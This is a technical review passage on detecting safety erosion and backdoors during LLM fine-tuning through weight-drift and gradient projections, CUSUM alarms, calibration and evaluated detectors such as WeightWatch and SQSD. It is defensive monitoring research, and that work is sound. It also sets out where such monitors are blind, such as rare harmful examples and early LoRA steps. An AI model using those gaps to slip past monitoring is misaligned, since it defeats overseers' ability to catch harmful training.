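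Zhang, He and colleagues compared single refusals with an average over 256, which is close to a split-sample test, and the leading safety directions agreed well. A stricter test would compare two separate sets of refusals with different wording. If the directions agreed only when the wording matched, they would reflect a stock phrase more than refusal itself.

Some ordinary fine-tuning gradients may be stable too. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that the main directions of fine-tuning on clean data settled within two steps and attributes this to a large gap in the spectrum.

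The drift of a finished run also reflects its data. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fully fine-tuned two small language models on instructions, Wikipedia text and code, then compared the top 16 output directions of the drifts. The overlap was 0.26 to 0.51 between runs on different samples of the same kind of data, and 0.12 to 0.22 between runs on different kinds. Random subspaces would overlap by 0.02 to 0.04.

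The directions didn't show what a model had learned from preference pairs. Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preferences and another on the same pairs with half the labels swapped. On held-out pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about chance. Their drifts overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two runs on real preferences. The shared texts and training method seem to have determined the directions far more than the preferences did, although the real and half-swapped runs also shared half their labels.

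### Choosing the rank for a detector

Before a company tracks gradient directions, it should measure the split-batch floor on the model and data it will monitor. To do this, it computes the gradient of each weight matrix at the starting weights on two separate training-size batches, then compares the leading directions at several ranks. It should track no more directions than reproduce across the two batches, after correcting for chance agreement.

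A reproducible rank of 39 is a total that could come from 20 exact matches and 108 weak ones, so the top 39 directions may not all be reliable. The company therefore has to repeat the test at the rank it chooses. For models about 4,096 wide, Thomas's results suggest starting at a rank of 20 or below.

This limit applies only to detection, because directions that change with every batch can still help training. When Thomas halved GaLore's rank from 128 to 64, Pythia-1B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 27.9 to 29.8.

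The company should also repeat the measurement during the run. *Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) points out that the leading singular directions mainly capture noise once it outweighs the true gradient. This can happen late in training, when the true gradient becomes small.

Limiting a tracker's rank to reproducible directions can make it miss rare harmful examples. If a batch of 16 contains one harmful example, only one half of the batch includes its gradient. The directions specific to that example will fail the split-batch test even though they are real, and the tracker will discard them. A projection onto a fixed safety subspace can still register the example, because it doesn't require a direction to appear in both halves.

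## Turning projections into an alarm

Projecting weight changes onto safety directions gives one reading per weight matrix at every check. Before a company can use these readings to stop a run, it has to decide what to project, how to combine the readings, and how high they may go in a harmless run.

### Gradient, update or drift

The raw gradient is the easiest signal to read because training already computes it. But it comes from a single batch, and the optimizer changes its direction before updating the weights. Adam's first step moves every weight by the full learning rate, however small that weight's gradient is, so a gradient of (3, −1) produces a step along (−1, 1). This is 27 degrees away from the plain gradient descent step.

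This rescaling can push the weights along a safety direction even if the gradient has no component in that direction. *Bilinear Optimization Divergence* (2026) gives an example with a protected direction along (1, 1) and a gradient of (1, −1), which is at right angles to it. If the optimizer doubles the second entry, the update becomes (1, −2), with 10% of its energy along the protected direction.

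The effect is about as large in real training. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating driving software, removed a protected subspace from each gradient before AdamW used it. Almost none of the gradient remained in that subspace, but 10.4% of AdamW's update to one type of matrix did lie there. Plain gradient descent had no such leak. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, did the same with a small Qwen model, and 69% of the final weight change lay in the protected directions. Their method protects 99% of the directions on each side of a matrix, so more than 99% of a random change would have lain in them. Projecting Adam's step instead of the gradient reduced the leak to zero.

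A detector should measure the actual change in the weights rather than the gradient, because an Adam step can fail a check that the gradient behind it passes (*Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, 2026).

The reference should remain the plain refusal gradient, because the first-order change in refusal loss is the inner product of that gradient with the actual movement of the weights. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing training data, likewise compares the plain gradient of the target examples with the Adam update that each candidate example would cause, as *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains.

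AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the training data. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, the weights shrink by 0.02% over 1,000 steps. The company knows both settings, so it can subtract this shrinkage.

The total drift averages out much of the noise in single steps, but it responds slowly to a late change. Suppose a run has drifted 10 units, none of them along the safety direction. New data then move the weights 1 unit along that direction and 1 unit along another new direction. The safety direction now accounts for about 1% of the total drift's energy (its squared length) but 50% of the recent movement's. A detector should therefore measure the change since the last check as well as the total drift.

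### LoRA's random starting directions

LoRA normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero at the start. The first step therefore changes only B. Leaving out LoRA's scaling factor, plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight matrix by

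ΔW = −η G AᵀA,

as Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, show. Every row of this change is a combination of the rows of A. At rank 16, the change can respond to only 16 of the 4,096 input directions, and chance selected those 16. Adam would change B differently, but A still wouldn't move in the first step, so the restriction is the same.

When the rows of A are orthonormal, AᵀA is the projection onto their span (*Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, 2026). This span is random, and a lemma in *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) shows that its overlap with a fixed direction stays close to the chance level.

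A detector with 20 input-side safety directions has a chance energy fraction of 0.49%. Even if the full gradient lay entirely in those 20 directions, the first LoRA step would have an energy fraction of only about 0.85%, or (16 + 19)/4,096. Early input-side readings are therefore near chance whatever the training data, and a threshold set using full fine-tuning would not flag any of them.

The output side doesn't have this problem under plain gradient descent, because every column of GAᵀA is a combination of the gradient's own columns. Comparing whole matrices also works. If the gradient points exactly along a reference matrix, the first LoRA step has a cosine of about √(16/4,096), or 0.06, with plain descent along that reference, whereas two random matrices of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.0002.

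Hu and colleagues confirmed experimentally that the data still leaves traces when A is random. They trained image classifiers with LoRA and tried to tell from the result whether a specific image had been in the training set. Their attack scored runs with the image higher than runs without it more than 99% of the time, at every LoRA rank from 16 to 512. The attacker knew all the other training images, so a company can't expect such accuracy from a safety monitor.

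After the first step, B is no longer zero and A starts to change too. To first order, the change in the weights is then B ΔA + ΔB A, and the input side gradually comes to reflect the data. LoRA-FA is a variant that never changes A, so the drift stays within the 16 random input directions and an input-side energy fraction remains near chance for the entire run.

Some versions of LoRA take their starting factors from the largest or smallest singular vectors of the original weights, or from the first gradient (Takeda, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026, *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation*). The initial overlap then depends on the method. If B doesn't start at zero, the detector also has to subtract the initial value of BA from its current value.

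Takeda and colleagues' main point is that, for any invertible matrix M, replacing B with BM⁻¹ and A with MA leaves the product BA and the loss unchanged. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 1) gives the same matrix as (−1, −2) times (−3, −1). A detector that compared the rows would register a complete reversal even though the model was identical. Within one run the factors usually change gradually, so comparing A with its own recent values is less misleading. But a comparison with a reference or another run has to use the product BA.

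### Scores for a single check

An energy fraction has no sign and doesn't measure how far the weights have moved. Springer and colleagues use an overlap score, cᵀFc, where c is the compressed drift and F is the compressed Fisher matrix. This score grows with the drift's length and gives more weight to directions that refusals are more sensitive to, but it also has no sign.

A signed projection keeps the direction of movement. Wang and colleagues use one to score individual training examples. They compute the LoRA update that one example would cause and scale each matrix's update to length 1. For each matrix, they then subtract the update's projection on the safety vector from its projection on the danger vector. The score is the sum of these differences over all matrices.

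To test each part of the score, they ranked Dolly examples, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on groups of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking. The table shows the resulting attack success rates, in percent.

| Score | Riskiest group | Middle group | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger minus safety | 71.3 | 10.2 | 2.6 |
| Danger only | 68.4 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Safety only | 27.1 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Danger minus safety, without scaling to length 1 | 13.1 | 41.3 | 0.6 |

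Most of the detection performance comes from the danger vector, and scaling matters more than the safety vector. Without scaling, examples with short answers tend to get high scores because their gradients are larger. *LESS* describes the same bias toward short examples.

A monitor of accumulated drift can score each projection by how many standard deviations it is above the average for harmless runs at the same check. If a matrix's projection at check 30 averages 0.20 in harmless runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a reading of 0.35 scores 3. This puts all the matrices on one scale and still registers an unusually long drift. Scaling every drift to length 1 would remove that information, which matters because a longer drift does more damage.

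### Running sums and change-point rules

Harmful data may raise every reading slightly without making any of them extreme. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − d), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ b.

Here zₜ is the standardized reading, d is an allowance for normal variation and b is the threshold. With d = 0.5 and readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6, the running sum is 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. With b = 2, the fifth reading would trigger an alarm.

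Suppose benign readings are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful data raise the mean to 1. With d = 0.5 and b = 6.2, the sum gives a false alarm about once in 3,000 readings, or in 2% of runs with 60 checks. It detects the harmful data after about 13 readings. A threshold on single readings, set to give the same false alarm rate, would take about 127 readings to detect the data and would miss 62% of harmful runs with 60 checks.

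The signed projection of the total drift is a running sum of the movements at each step. CUSUM also subtracts an allowance for normal movement at each step and resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative. If a run first moves 3 units toward refusal and then 5 units away, the drift's projection is 2, while a CUSUM with no allowance reaches 5. The reset prevents a customer from using early safe examples to offset later harmful ones. But the net drift of 2 may better describe the model's state, so both values are worth recording.

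Statisticians have extended CUSUM to changes whose direction is unknown. Xie, Xie and Moustakides (2018), in *Sequential Subspace Changepoint Detection*, study a stream of vectors that is pure noise until energy appears along a new direction. If both distributions are known exactly, the best rule adds the log of their likelihood ratio at each step. Their Subspace-CUSUM replaces the unknown direction with an estimate û from the next w vectors and adds

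(ûᵀxₜ)² − d.

Estimating û from later vectors keeps it independent of xₜ, but it delays every alarm by w steps. The allowance d has to lie between the average squared projection before the change and the average after it. For vectors with k entries, such a value exists only if approximately

w > (k − 1)(1 + ρ)/ρ²,

where ρ is the energy along the new direction divided by the noise variance. With k = 4,096 and ρ = 1, the window would have to hold more than 8,190 vectors. At one vector per step, most fine-tuning runs would end before the first estimate. If the detector first projects each vector onto 20 reference directions, the window needs only 39. With a single fixed reference direction, there is nothing to estimate and no delay.

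*Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several new directions at once. In its simulations, the running sum detected weak changes sooner than a rule based on the largest eigenvalue in the current window, but the eigenvalue rule was sometimes faster for strong changes. The simulated vectors had only 5 to 20 entries.

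These methods assume independent, normally distributed vectors, a known noise level, and an abrupt change. Training violates most of these assumptions because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced, the learning rate changes on a schedule, and the fine-tuning data may be harmful from the first step.

With momentum at the common setting of 0.9, successive momentum averages have a correlation of 0.9 even if the gradients are independent. The variance of a long sum of these averages is then about 19 times what it would be if they were independent, so a threshold from the standard formulas would cause far too many false alarms. Measuring the total change over blocks of 20 steps removes most of this correlation.

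Subspace-CUSUM squares the projections, so it also responds as strongly to movement toward refusal as to movement away from it. Monitoring changes in gradient size has the same defect. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, the gradient spiked when the data switched from risky to safe financial advice, and again when the data switched back. A change-point rule on gradient size would have flagged the improvement too. A plain CUSUM of signed projections is better for a safety monitor.

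### Calibration on benign runs

Lee, Xie and colleagues set their thresholds by simulating noise. Nobody can simulate normal fine-tuning that way, so a company has to set its thresholds from real benign runs with the same training method, LoRA rank, starting values, learning rate, batch size and length as the runs it will monitor. These settings can vary even within one study. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005 to trace the drift and 0.00005 to evaluate their risk scores, so a drift limit set at the lower rate would be of little use at the higher one.

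The company also has to test the models produced by the calibration runs, since fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can erode safety. If it counts runs as benign when their models have stopped refusing harmful requests, the detector will treat dangerous weight updates as normal.

False alarms also increase with the number of readings. If a detector checks each of Llama-2-7B's 224 large matrices 60 times during a run, it makes 13,440 comparisons. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per comparison, it will raise about 13 false alarms per benign run on average. To keep the expected number at 0.02 per run, the rate per comparison has to be about 0.00015%. For normally distributed readings, this raises the threshold from 3.1 to 4.7 standard deviations.

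That correction is stricter than necessary when the matrices move together. A more direct method is to record each benign run's highest score across all matrices and checks, then set the threshold so that only 2% of those maximums exceed it. This accounts for correlations between the scores.

Averaging the matrices at each check leaves 60 comparisons instead of 13,440. It also strengthens a weak signal that many matrices share. If every matrix shifts by half a standard deviation and their noise is independent, the average over all 224 matrices shifts by 7.5 of its own standard deviations. But a shift of 5 standard deviations in a single matrix moves the average by only 0.33 of its standard deviations. A detector therefore needs both the average and the largest single score, with a separate threshold for each.

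A reliable estimate of the false alarm rate takes many benign runs. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) evaluated a monitor on 36 runs, 12 of which stayed benign. A detector that raised no alarm in 12 benign runs could still have a false alarm rate as high as 22%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 benign runs without an alarm, and none of those runs can be used to set the threshold.

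The same study counts early alarms separately from alarms in runs that stay benign. An ordinary count treats an alarm shortly before the model becomes dangerous as a false alarm, even though that is when a company wants it.

### How many alarms are correct

Suppose 1% of fine-tuning runs are dangerous, and a detector flags 2% of safe runs and misses 1.8% of dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags about 98 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 safe runs, so only about a third of its 296 alarms are correct.

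| Share of runs that are dangerous | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are correct | 5% | 33% | 85% |

Catching every dangerous run would barely change the middle figure, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 50%. These rates have to be calculated per run, because a detector with a 2% false alarm rate at each of 60 independent checks would flag 70% of benign runs.

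One correct alarm in three is too few to justify cancelling customers' jobs automatically, but enough to decide which models to test during training. The company would interrupt 296 runs for a test instead of 10,000.

### Computing cost

Storing sixteen directions for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 65,536 numbers, and projecting one gradient or update onto them takes 268 million multiplications. Training the same matrix on a batch of 8,192 tokens takes about 412 billion multiplications, so the projection adds less than 0.1%. With a batch of 512 tokens, it adds about 1%, or less if the detector runs only every tenth or twentieth step.

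LoRA requires even less computation, because the detector never has to form the product BA. If the reference directions are the columns of U, it can compute UᵀB first, which takes about a million multiplications at rank 16. In full fine-tuning, measuring the length of the drift requires a copy of the starting weights, which takes up about 13 GB for Llama-2-7B in a 16-bit format. Computing the projections doesn't require this copy, since the detector can add up the projections of the individual updates.

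Refreshing the reference gradient takes more compute than projecting updates onto it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), which keeps a similar set of reference gradients, reports that its method adds a few backward passes at each refresh and a few inner products per step. Recomputing the refusal gradient every 16 steps on 50 exchanges of 100 tokens each adds about 4% to the compute for training on batches of 8,192 tokens.

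Reading each example separately would help catch the few harmful examples that disappear in a batch average. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, do this without building the full gradient, by compressing each token's input activations and output errors separately. With 16 reference directions on each side instead of their random ones, this method would add about 0.3% to the compute for training a matrix.

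Reddy and colleagues also cut the running time by 92% by computing gradients only for the last four blocks of the model. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. At that speed, a company could screen a customer's 5,000 examples on one processor in under three minutes before training starts. But they chose four blocks using a math test, so the last four may not be the best place to look for safety erosion.

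### A complete monitor

The following monitor is for LoRA runs. It uses the gradient of the refusal loss as the reference direction for each weight matrix, so a positive reading means that, to first order, the weights have moved in a direction that makes refusals less likely.

```
BEFORE TRAINING
  for each weight matrix m:
      R[m] = 16 leading patterns of the refusal-loss gradient,
             scaled to length 1
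  from benign runs with the same settings:
      mean[m,t], sd[m,t] = average and spread of each reading
      spread[t]          = spread of the average score at check t
      limit_sum, limit_max = values that 1% of benign runs exceed
  S = 0;  watch = false;  previous[m] = 0 for every m

AT EACH CHECK t (every step up to step 20, then every 20 steps)
  save the adapter and the optimizer state
  for each weight matrix m:
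      position = inner product of (scale * B[m] A[m]) with R[m]
      z[m] = (position - previous[m] - mean[m,t]) / sd[m,t]
      previous[m] = position
  Z = (average of all z[m]) / spread[t]
  S = max(0, S + Z - 0.5)

  if S > limit_sum or the largest z[m] > limit_max:
      watch = true
  if watch:
      pause training
      test the model on 300 harmful prompts
      if refusal has fallen too far:
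          test saved checkpoints, newest first, until one passes
          restore that checkpoint and send the data for review
      else:
          continue training

AFTER TRAINING
  test the model, whether or not there was an alarm
```

Two limits of 1% each keep the false alarm rate at or below 2% per run. The checks at every early step are meant to catch attacks that last only five steps. If the company refreshes R during a run, it must also refresh R in the calibration runs.

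The alarm starts a behavioral test because two alarms in three may be false. Training pauses during the test so that the model doesn't get worse. With 300 prompts, a refusal rate near 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the test can detect a ten-point fall but not a two-point one. Safety can collapse late in a run, so even if the model passes, the monitor repeats the test at every later check.

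Returning to an earlier checkpoint can preserve most of the model's skill at the customer's task. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saved checkpoints every few steps. In five of the seven cases of emergent misalignment they found, a checkpoint from before the misalignment appeared had at least 90% of the final model's skill at the task. The average over all seven was 93%. They chose these checkpoints by testing the models' behavior afterward, so an alarm that came later would save less. Refusal may also disappear earlier in training than the broader alignment they measured.

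Restarting from the checkpoint with the same data and settings would probably lead to the same result, so the company can first remove suspicious examples or lower the learning rate. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the original learning rate, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. The restart should also restore the saved optimizer state, because Adam's running averages would otherwise still contain gradients from the steps that triggered the alarm.

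## Measured results of detectors that read weight changes and gradients

Researchers have tested parts of such a monitor separately, mostly on models that had finished training. Some detectors measure the total change in a model's weights, and others score single training examples by their gradients. One measures a model's internal activity along the main directions in which its weights changed.

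Many of these studies report an AUC instead of error rates at a fixed threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three dangerous runs score 5, 4 and 2, and two safe runs score 3 and 1, the dangerous run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

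### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues computed their Overlap Score, which weights the compressed drift by the Fisher matrix of safe answers, after training had ended.

They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded each model's answers to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 5 (most harmful). He and colleagues had picked the 100 selected Alpaca examples using the examples' gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

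| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| 100 examples of risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
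| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was clearly higher for the harmful examples and both kinds of bad advice than for the summaries, random Alpaca examples and math problems. It did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the harmless data. This is a serious failure because those examples look harmless but raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random ones.

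A second weakness is that the math problems had a low Overlap Score, even though training on them raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 for risky financial advice. A threshold separating high scores from low ones would have let the math-trained model pass. The datasets with clearly high scores all contain bad advice or harmful answers, which someone reading the data might have noticed anyway.

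Springer and colleagues show the scores only in plots and give no threshold or error rates. They also don't report how well the length of the drift alone separates the datasets. The Overlap Score grows with the square of that length, so some of its success may come from length rather than direction. Dividing the score by the squared length would show whether it does.

With LoRA, the score no longer tracked harmfulness, even though Llama's harmfulness varied widely, from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new leading directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't cover, and that curvature matters more under LoRA.

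The compression may also be a cause. Reducing millions of entries to 4,096 random sums adds noise to every comparison. After compression, two unrelated vectors will have an average squared cosine of about 1/4,096, or 0.00024. If the full update has a cosine of 0.05 with a safety gradient, the squared cosine is 0.0025, ten times the noise. At rank 64, the first LoRA step in a matrix with 3,072 inputs would reduce the squared cosine to about 0.00005, a fifth of the noise. Comparing the LoRA factors with uncompressed reference gradients would avoid this noise.

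The Overlap Score requires a trained model, so a company can't use it to assess a dataset before training, but could compute it at checkpoints. Compressing the drift of one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 69 billion multiplications, or 17% of the work of training that matrix on 8,192 tokens. Checking once every 20 steps of that size would add less than 1% to the training computation.

### A classifier for finished adapters

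Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained a classifier to recognize harmful fine-tuning from the weights of finished LoRA adapters. The 38 adapters, all for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had rank 8 and changed only the query and value matrices of the attention layers:

| Number of adapters | How Paul made them |
|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary fine-tuning on answers that people had preferred ("healthy") |
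| 8 | DPO with the harmlessness preferences reversed, so that training favored the more harmful answer |
| 6 | DPO with the helpfulness preferences reversed |
| 10 | Directions from the model's activations, written into the adapter without training ("steering") |
| 4 | DPO runs from an earlier pilot study |

Paul trained a classifier on 23 adapters and tested it on 11 others. The classifier used the length of each matrix's drift, the concentration of its singular values, and the cosines between its leading output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. In the test, it separated healthy from drifted adapters with an AUC of 1.00.

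Training method is a serious confounder in this test. All the healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning and the others from DPO or steering, so a classifier that recognized only the training method would also have scored 1.00.

Comparing the two kinds of reversed preferences avoids the problem, because both groups were trained with DPO using the same settings. The AUC was again 1.00 with all features, but 0.83 with the value matrices alone and 0.50 with the query matrices alone. This test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

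The adapters also weren't independent. The DPO runs shared a random seed, used 200 training examples each, and differed mainly in length, from 50 to 2,000 steps. Runs with the same objective probably used the same 200 examples, so the classifier may have learned to recognize a dataset. Testing it on adapters trained with new seeds and new examples of the same preferences would check this.

When Paul applied a classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters to the steering adapters, the AUC was 0.00, meaning that every steering adapter got a lower drift score than every DPO adapter. Paul interprets this as a complete inversion, with DPO and steering moving the weights in opposite directions from the healthy adapters. But the steering adapters could score below the DPO adapters and still score above the healthy ones, and only a comparison with the healthy adapters would show that an alarm had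 missed them.

Models with the steering adapters produced incoherent text at every strength tested. Llama Guard rated 99.4% of their answers to harmful prompts as unsafe, while GPT-4o judged none of 300 answers harmful. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier doesn't work on adapters made a different way, but it doesn't show that the classifier would miss a working model that had lost its refusals.

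Paul also tested the models on HEx-PHI. The average attack success rate was 11.2% for the healthy adapters, 26.6% for reversed harmlessness and 15.3% for reversed helpfulness. Across these 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's drift probability and the attack success rate was 0.72. The probabilities were close to 0.001 for healthy adapters and 0.999 for DPO adapters, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. Most of the 24 adapters were probably also in the classifier's training set.

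Used as a safety alarm, the classifier would have flagged all 14 of these DPO adapters, including six that were barely more harmful than the healthy ones, so it is better at detecting a change in training than at detecting harm. Among the reversed-harmlessness adapters, the length of the drift had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with attack success, but both grew with the number of training steps.

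In the pilot study, a simple check of the drift's average length and rank would not have caught the adapters trained for 600 DPO steps. Those averages came within 4% of the healthy values, even though the model's behavior differed most from that of the healthy models at that point. The classifier still separated these adapters because it used the values for each layer instead of the averages.

### How evenly the drift spreads over its directions

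A detector could also ignore reference directions and look for an unusual spread of singular values. Lee and colleagues measured this with the participation ratio,

(Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴,

where the sᵢ are the singular values of the drift. The ratio is 1 if one pattern holds all the energy and 16 if 16 patterns hold equal shares. For singular values of 3 and 1, it is 100/82, or 1.22. Their score is the average ratio over the attention matrices, divided by the LoRA rank.

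The detector was meant to predict when a repair that removes the two strongest patterns of a finished drift would fail to restore refusal. It was calibrated on 75 benign LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different ranks, training lengths and parts of Alpaca. Three of the 75 runs exceeded the threshold of 0.546, a false alarm rate of 4%. The rate on new benign data could be higher, because the same runs were used to set the threshold.

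The detector missed 11 of 14 repair failures (79%), including all ten that came from ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples. The missed runs scored between 0.30 and 0.37, well within the benign range, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag many harmless runs.

Repair failure is not the same as safety erosion, but another of their experiments suggests that the participation ratio would detect erosion no better. They trained the same model on 100 examples with different harmful shares, three times for each share:

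| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average participation ratio | 3.81 | 3.71 | 3.76 | 3.75 | 3.49 |
| Average energy in the two strongest patterns | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% | 69% |

In runs with these mixtures, 5% harmful data was enough to lower the refusal rate from above 90% to 10% or less. The participation ratio, which measures how many directions a drift uses, hardly changed, and it differed by up to 0.34 between runs with the same share of harmful data. It was also slightly lower for purely harmful data, although the detector flags high values. The ratio therefore gave almost no indication of whether the model still refused.

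### Unusual inputs to a finished model

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) presents WeightWatch, which uses weight changes to monitor what people ask a finished model. It was designed for open models whose training data are secret, and it mainly targets backdoors, which are hidden phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests.

WeightWatch subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and decomposes the difference. In each layer, it keeps the top 20 output directions of two matrices, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part. For every token, it computes the cosine between the model's activations and each direction. It records the lowest and highest values in normal traffic, flags any input with a value outside this range, then widens the range to include that value.

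If n inputs come from the same source in random order, the last one has a 2/n probability of setting a new minimum or maximum for a given direction, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take 256,000 normal inputs. The measured false alarm rates were below 1% in all the backdoor tests.

| Training method | Number of trigger types | Backdoor uses flagged |
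|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% for four types, 67% for one |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 100% for two types, 93% for one |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 1 | 99.8% |

Zhong and Raghunathan give detection rates of 93% to 100% in their text, but their table also lists 67% for the LoRA model. They attribute the low rate to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal traffic, and report much better detection with other words. On the five models with poisoned feedback, WeightWatch flagged 98.7% to 100% of the triggers. BEAT, an earlier detector that doesn't use the weights, flagged 0.3% to 32% at a false alarm rate of 2%.

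WeightWatch was also tested on three models that developers had trained to forget a topic. It flagged 91% of one model's answers to questions about Harry Potter and 95% of another's answers to harmful questions. It flagged only 36% of answers from the third, which had been trained to forget dangerous biology and computer security.

These results are good evidence that the main directions of a drift contain information about what fine-tuning taught the model. But they don't show that the directions could predict a loss of refusal. A backdoor changes the model's response to a rare phrase, while ordinary safety erosion affects many requests. If harmful requests are already part of normal traffic, they will fall within the recorded range. In its published form, WeightWatch also can't stop a training run, because it starts from the finished weights.

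### Scoring single training examples

The gradient scores for individual examples go back to He and colleagues' selection method. They computed the average gradient of several harmful answers, g_harm, and of refusals to the same requests, g_safe. As Reddy and colleagues describe it, an example with gradient g gets the score

g · g_harm − g · g_safe,

where all gradients come from only the first ten tokens of the answer. A high score means that training on the example should make harmful answers more likely relative to refusals. This method found the harmless-looking Alpaca examples that did so much damage to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

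Wang and colleagues' danger-minus-safety score, SQSD, uses vectors from complete training runs instead of the two average gradients. For example, if the danger vector is (1, 0) and the safety vector is (0, 1), an update of (0.8, −0.6) scores 1.4 and an update of (0.6, 0.8) scores −0.2.

To compare this score with others, they ranked the examples in Dolly and in Alpaca, took five groups of 1,000 from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. They did this with Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gap in the table is the difference in attack success rate between the riskiest and safest groups, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset. The last column counts the combinations in which the rate fell from each group to the next.

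| Score | Average gap, percentage points | Groups in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| SQSD, danger vector from BeaverTails | 55.3 | 5 of 6 |
| SQSD, danger vector from Aegis, another safety dataset | 44.5 | 5 of 6 |
| A reward model that reads the example | 43.8 | 1 of 6 |
| LARF, which compares activations in safety-sensitive layers | 33.8 | 0 of 6 |
| He and colleagues' gradient score | 6.7 | 1 of 6 |
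| Self-Inf-N, which looks for gradient outliers | 6.5 | 0 of 6 |

SQSD ranks the middle groups much more reliably than the other methods. For finding the worst examples, its advantage depends on the danger vector. With the Aegis vector, its average gap was hardly larger than that of the reward model, which uses only the text and needs no gradients. LARF had the largest gap of any method for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, at 83.1 points, but its gap was close to zero for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

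The low figure for He and colleagues' score is compatible with their original result because they selected the top 100 examples, while this test used groups of 1,000 and required the score to rank the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves.

SQSD rankings of training data also predicted risk for models other than the one that produced them. When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on data ranked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success rates were 42.6% for the riskiest group and 1.6% for the safest. With rankings from Qwen3-8B, the rates for the larger Qwen3-32B were 28.9% and 2.0%. Scores from LoRA gradients also predicted the order of risk in full fine-tuning, although the gap was smaller, with rates of 10.7% and 2.6%. A company could therefore score a dataset once with a small model and use the ranking for several larger ones.

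Wang and colleagues compute the danger part of the score at a checkpoint from an earlier fine-tuning run, where safety is especially sensitive to movement along the danger vector. When they computed it at less sensitive weights, the riskiest Dolly group raised Qwen3-8B's attack success rate to only 38.4%, compared with 71.3% for the sensitive checkpoint. Scoring examples only at the original weights may therefore miss some of the risk, but choosing a better checkpoint requires a trial run.

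Reddy and colleagues developed SimpleLoRIF, a fast method for large datasets. It stores only the strongest pattern of each compressed gradient, as a column u and a row v, and computes the similarity between two examples by summing (u · u′)(v · v′) over the matrices.

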